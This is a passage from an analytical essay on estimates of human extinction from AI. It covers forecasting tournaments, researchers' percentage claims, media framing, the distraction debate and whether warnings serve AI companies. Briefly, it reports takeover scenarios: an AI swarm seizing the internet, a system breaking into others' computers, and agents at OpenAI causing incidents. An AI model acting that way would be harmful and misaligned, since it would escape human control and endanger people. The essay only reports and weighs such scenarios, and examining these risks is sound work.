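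This error affects the superforecasters' estimate of extinction. When the organisers asked them to suppose that very advanced AI would exist by 2070, their figure for extinction by AI rose more than fourfold, to about 1%. They had stopped forecasting a month before ChatGPT came out. If AI has since advanced faster than they expected, their estimate of 0.38% is probably too low by their own reasoning. However, someone can predict test scores correctly and still be wrong about whether a very capable system would kill everyone.

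The most worrying result came from a separate survey of the public. When people were asked for a percentage, their median estimate of extinction risk was 5%. When people were asked for odds, and given examples of very unlikely events, the median was one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. One of the institute's employees, speaking for himself, thought the way the question was put would affect the tournament's participants less, because the experts already had considered views and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. That seems likely, but the tournament did not test it. The participants had also seen a list of earlier estimates of the risk from AI, several of them exactly 5%, which may have pulled some answers towards that figure.

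### Rees's even odds and the "10%" of September 2026

In a popular book in 2003, Martin Rees gave his opinion that civilisation had about an even chance of lasting the century. His estimate covered all dangers, not only AI, and civilisation could collapse without everyone dying. Beard and Torres were right to see little scientific value in the figure, since other scientists could not check it by repeating a calculation. Readers did learn from it that Britain's Astronomer Royal, who had no product to sell, thought the danger substantial.

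The extinction estimate that circulated in September 2026 came from Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He was supporting Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic after four months and accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher who supported Coxon, said that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years and that senior employees were generally the most worried. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* reports all three statements.

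Some journalists merged these statements. The Irish Times reported that a "whistleblower" at Anthropic had forecast a risk of more than 10% by 2030, which combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's date. Hubinger's estimate covers the decade ending in 2036. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over those ten years, only about four of the ten percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. Hubinger may not think the risk is spread evenly, but he did not make the forecast that the newspaper reported.

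In the same week, the campaign group ControlAI claimed that the heads of AI companies put the chance of AI ending all human life at 10–25%. UnHerd (2026) reports that ControlAI had drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. The 10–25% figure is a campaign's summary of what other people believe, and it has no stated time period.

Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for making a superintelligent system safe and is not clearly on track to have one. That is probably better evidence than his percentage estimate, because it concerns his own job. The estimate also depends on what other companies, governments and armies will do, and he may know no more about that than anyone else who follows the news.

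Two experts who give the same estimate may fear different things. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, respondents named what they considered the main misconception about catastrophic risk. One said it was the belief that such a risk is impossible. Another said people wrongly expect catastrophe to come from rogue AI, when it might come from slow harm to society. A third thought the pressing danger was companies that use AI unethically.

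### Whether a rough number is better than none

The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced in 2026, just after winning a Fields Medal, that he would give up mathematical research to work on AI safety. Gowers, who advises the institute Tsimerman then founded, explains the case for it by calculating that if mathematicians can reduce the risk of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. This is 0.1% of about 8.2 billion people.

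Here 0.1% means 0.1 percentage points, such as a fall from 3% to 2.9%. If the mathematicians instead removed a thousandth of a 3% risk, the expected saving would be about 246,000 lives. That is still a great many, but the estimate depends heavily on which meaning of 0.1% is used.

Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves the same number of lives whatever the starting risk, but the cut is harder to achieve when that risk is small. If the risk is 10%, the mathematicians would have to remove a hundredth of it. If it is 0.38%, as the superforecasters thought, they would have to remove more than a quarter, which is a lot to expect of one small institute. Nobody has measured how much such research reduces the risk. Gowers uses the calculation to show why the work is worth trying.

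Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford's institute for AI ethics, distrusts such figures altogether. In her book *Prophecy*, she compares two sets of estimates. In 2023 nine "expert forecasters" gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200, while the estimates from the 2022 tournament were 2.1% for an AI catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction by AI. She concludes that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", so they reveal little about the world. She told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses influenced by what people want to happen.

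Part of the scatter disappears when one looks at what each person was estimating.

| Who gave the figure | Event | By when | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rees, 2003 | Civilisation does not survive | End of the century | About 50% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 2.1% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills everyone | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI kills everyone | 2100 | 3% |
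| Nine forecasters, 2023 | AI kills most of humanity | 2200 | 30.5% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills everyone | About 2036 | More than 10% |
| ControlAI, describing company heads, 2026 | AI kills everyone | No date | 10–25% |

Véliz's highest figure is about eighty times her lowest, but it covers an extra century and a disaster that some people survive. The superforecasters and the AI experts answered the same question and still differed by a factor of eight. That disagreement is enough to support a weaker version of her argument, that nobody should treat any of these figures as a measurement. It doesn't show that the figures contain no information. Véliz herself writes that the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, which she could not say if she thought every figure equally uninformative.

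Huw Price, a co-founder of CSER, has given the best-developed reply to scepticism about rough probabilities. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that made its booster rockets had warned that rubber-like seals might fail in the cold, but NASA officials objected to a delay and the company's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was about one in 100. Nobody had large statistical trials to settle the matter, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch.

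Price says decision-makers often have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. He suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 38,000 times higher. The comparison is loose, since the aviation rate is per flight and the superforecasters' is per century, but the gap is large enough that even people who accept the lowest estimate in the table have reason to take the danger seriously.

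The principle needs some limit. If one in 100,000 is an acceptable risk for a crew of seven, and the acceptable risk falls in proportion to the number of people in danger, then for eight billion people it would be about one in a hundred trillion. Nobody could show that any new technology was that safe. Price considers this objection and answers that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny, which is a good answer as long as those experts are worth listening to. But his principle shows only that a danger deserves attention, and people who accept it can still disagree about whether to fund research, regulate companies or ban a technology.

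The tournament provides some evidence that rough estimates can be good enough for small decisions. The organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of a hundred new researchers, among the various risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, although they disagreed about how dangerous it was. The superforecasters put nuclear war first in their final answers when asked to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody had yet spent anything. These people had all chosen to spend months on existential risk, so a finance minister might divide the money differently.

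### How the public heard about the danger

When Cambridge announced its plans for CSER in November 2012, the BBC's headline was about a robot uprising, although the founders had also listed biotechnology and climate change among the dangers they wanted to study. A robot uprising is easier to picture than a failure of the food supply, and the centre has had to explain ever since that it works on both.

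Stephen Cave, who helped found the Leverhulme Centre, and Kanta Dihal, then his colleague there, have studied where such pictures come from. Their 2019 survey of 300 works of fiction and non-fiction about intelligent machines found four common hopes, each paired with a fear. For example, people hope that machines will free them from work but fear that nobody will need them. They also hope that machines will give them power over others but fear that the machines will turn against them. In a separate survey, Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan asked 1,078 people in Britain about these four hopes and four fears. Only two, easier lives and longer lives, excited respondents more than they worried them. Many respondents also felt that they had no influence over how AI developed.

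This research shows what people already have in mind when they read a warning. It can't show whether the warning is right, because a familiar story may happen to describe a real danger. Bostrom calls the tendency to dismiss dangers that would make dull stories "good-story bias", and Beard and Torres apply the idea to science fiction. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports a humanities scholar's similar complaint about Bostrom and Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute. The scholar thought the wonderful stories in their books made the danger easy to talk about but were no evidence that the greatest risk lay there.

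In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that the world should give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists and the chief executives of the three leading AI laboratories signed it. According to *AI 14 a very good sentence*, a newsletter that welcomed the statement, CNN and *The New York Times* both focused on extinction, and nobody laughed when a reporter raised the subject at the White House. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in *AI going rogue?* that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, echoed the warning in a speech to the European Parliament.

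The sentence contained no probability, date or proposed law, which probably made it easier for so many people to sign. Its influence in Brussels and Washington is good evidence that a short statement by famous people gets attention, but officials could repeat it without examining any research. The statement also put university scientists and company executives on the same list. Critics who now call extinction the industry's story can point to the executives' signatures, although the scientists who signed had no common employer and many had no AI company to promote.

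Several people and organisations issued warnings about AI in autumn 2026. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks spoke in a personal capacity. In its official response, Anthropic stressed that its models had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and asked for a lawful way for companies to coordinate the pace of their releases. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI systems might be able to take over the internet within a year. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run rival companies, supported calls for a slower pace. ControlAI went much further and wanted the British government to ban the development of superintelligent systems.

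Some academics responded by examining the scenarios instead of arguing about percentages. In CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* (2026), Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, ranked five scenarios from least to most likely. He doubted that a paperclip-making machine could cover the planet with factories, because it would need planning permission and people would take it to court. An engineered virus worried him more, especially after Stanford researchers used AI to help make 16 new viruses. But he argued that viruses that spread easily usually kill a smaller share of the people they infect. The scenario he ranked most likely was a gradual breakdown in which lost jobs, misinformation and political division leave society unable to support itself.

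Readers can check Walsh's reasoning but not Hubinger's percentage. They might object, for example, that a machine prepared to break into other companies' computers would not wait for planning permission, or that someone designing a virus may be able to avoid the usual trade-off between spread and severity. But Walsh assigns no probabilities, so a government can't work out from his ranking how much to spend on any of these dangers.

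### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

People have complained for at least ten years that fear of future AI draws attention away from present harms, but the targets of the complaint have changed. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told scientists and others to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (September 2026) directed the complaint at technology executives. She thinks they are getting rich while the public argues about apocalypse and redemption instead of data centres and AI weapons.

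Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint on ordinary readers in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second 1,500 there and 1,500 in Britain, and the third 4,800 in the United States. Participants were assigned to read five headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that style differences would not affect the answers. Participants then rated various outcomes of AI.

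People who read about extinction became more inclined to think that AI could cause it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both the first and third experiments. Their concern about immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, did not consistently fall. People in every group still considered the immediate harms more likely than the existential ones.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which suggests distraction. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and testing that many will probably produce a few striking results by chance. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and in the larger third experiment the rating rose slightly. The evidence is therefore mostly against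 distraction, though the paper's title is firmer than its conclusion that there is no consistent evidence of it.

Participants in the experiments also read only five news items, once, and answered straight away, whereas someone who follows the news may read about extinction for months. And although a person can worry more about every issue at once, a regulator with ten staff can't investigate them all at the same time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, noting that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention, which are largely what Lennard's complaint is about.

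*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides a little evidence about which AI risks concern experts most. It asked 272 experts to choose their top three from 24 kinds of risk for the years 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Dangerous capabilities in AI systems came lower, with 21.6%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so no single fear dominates. But the question covered only five years, so experts who fear extinction in the 2040s would have had no reason to choose it.

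Swoboda and colleagues think talk of extinction could distract from present harms if it is very abstract, concerns only systems that don't yet exist, and plays down those harms. They accept that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could also draw attention away from present harms. CSER's work doesn't fit this description well, since its researchers told Parliament about injustice and fragile systems. Price asks for a community that studies both short-term and long-term risks, partly because decisions made about AI now may limit what people can do later. For instance, a regulator that requires companies to report when their systems misbehave would learn about both kinds of risk.

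### Whether the warnings serve AI companies

*Will AI Kill Us All?* (LaBossiere, 2026) gives several reasons why a company might want people to think its product could kill them. Frightened politicians may pass rules that rich companies can afford to follow and new competitors can't. A product powerful enough to end humanity also sounds powerful enough to replace a workforce, so the warning also advertises the product. And an American company can say that China will build the dangerous system if the company doesn't, which helps it win defence contracts.

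The philosopher LaBossiere considers whether the people giving the warnings are lying, sincere and right, or sincere and mistaken. He does not infer that the warnings are false, and even a liar might be right by accident. If the people giving them are sincere and right, he thinks somebody should stop them, just as neighbours would stop a man whose hobby might blow up the street. If they are sincere but mistaken, he would still stop them unless everyone else knew the danger was imaginary. His argument is more awkward for the companies than the charge that the warnings are just marketing, because it implies that they have no good reason to carry on.

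Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, argue in *AI's existential crisis* that because the public funds and fuels AI, it should demand more than promises of economic growth from companies that warn of the technology's existential risks. Their argument does not depend on whether the companies are sincere. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can agree with it, since a firm that describes its own product as a possible threat to everyone has given the public a reason to ask for more.

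The events of 2026 count against the idea that the warnings are only marketing. OpenAI twice paused training and reportedly shelved a model, as the previous section described. Pauses cost money and give rivals time to catch up. Mint's *AI race* adds that Anthropic mentioned existential dangers in the prospectus for its sale of shares. A prospectus is an unlikely place to seek publicity by frightening people, though companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of. But OpenAI paused after its own agents had caused incidents, so it may have been worried about hacking, lawsuits or regulators. The pauses show that it took some danger seriously, but not that its managers expect extinction.

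The companies' attitude to regulation is also mixed. TechCentral.ie points out that Altman, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had recently attended a meeting of G20 technology ministers at which the American government urged other countries to regulate AI lightly. That doesn't fit a plan to shut out rivals with strict rules, and fits better with Reuters' reading, quoted by TechCentral.ie, that the companies want either fewer rules or a hand in writing them. ControlAI's bill would forbid the largest companies from building what they most want to build, so campaigners and companies can both talk about extinction while asking for opposite things.

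Ball says in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. The industry has certainly spread the story but did not invent it, since Turing, Bostrom and CSER's founders were all worried about machines before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Anyone alleging self-interest has to direct the charge at particular speakers. Price, for example, has no AI model to sell, though his co-founder Jaan Tallinn invested in Anthropic years after they founded CSER.

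### Whether fear hands power to the wrong people

Véliz thinks forecasts of doom, or at least the panic over them, make disaster more likely. Frightened people may become paralysed, or may give more power to people who promise safety but don't deserve that power. She warns of companies that sell protection from risk while adding to it, and compares today's executives with the bankers of 2008, who gambled with other people's money. In her view, the future "doesn't get predicted – it gets produced", and a prophet who persuades everyone that one future is coming gains power over them.

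A single percentage can encourage fatalism by making extinction sound beyond human control, when it depends on what companies and governments choose to do. Forecasters can avoid this by giving one figure for a world in which laboratories slow down and another for one in which they race. Most people who warn about AI also want others to act, and Coxon's stated reason for speaking out was that slowing down would help.

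Her claim about power has less support. She offers an analogy with the financial crisis and a general observation about fear, but no case in which a warning about AI led people to give up power they should have kept. Cremer and Kemp show that governments can tighten their authority in an emergency, but their examples are wars and natural disasters, where the danger was already visible. So far, some politicians have responded to AI warnings by proposing bans, while the American government has urged other countries to do little.

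It also matters who would gain the power. Fear could lead voters to support an elected government that inspects AI companies, which would take power away from the executives Véliz distrusts. It could also lead voters to trust one "responsible" company with a technology forbidden to others, which would give those executives more power. Hoes and Gilardi already asked participants in their second experiment about their support for AI policies. In a further experiment, researchers could show some people a warning about extinction and others an ordinary story about AI, then ask both groups whether a parliament, a regulator or the companies should decide what gets built.
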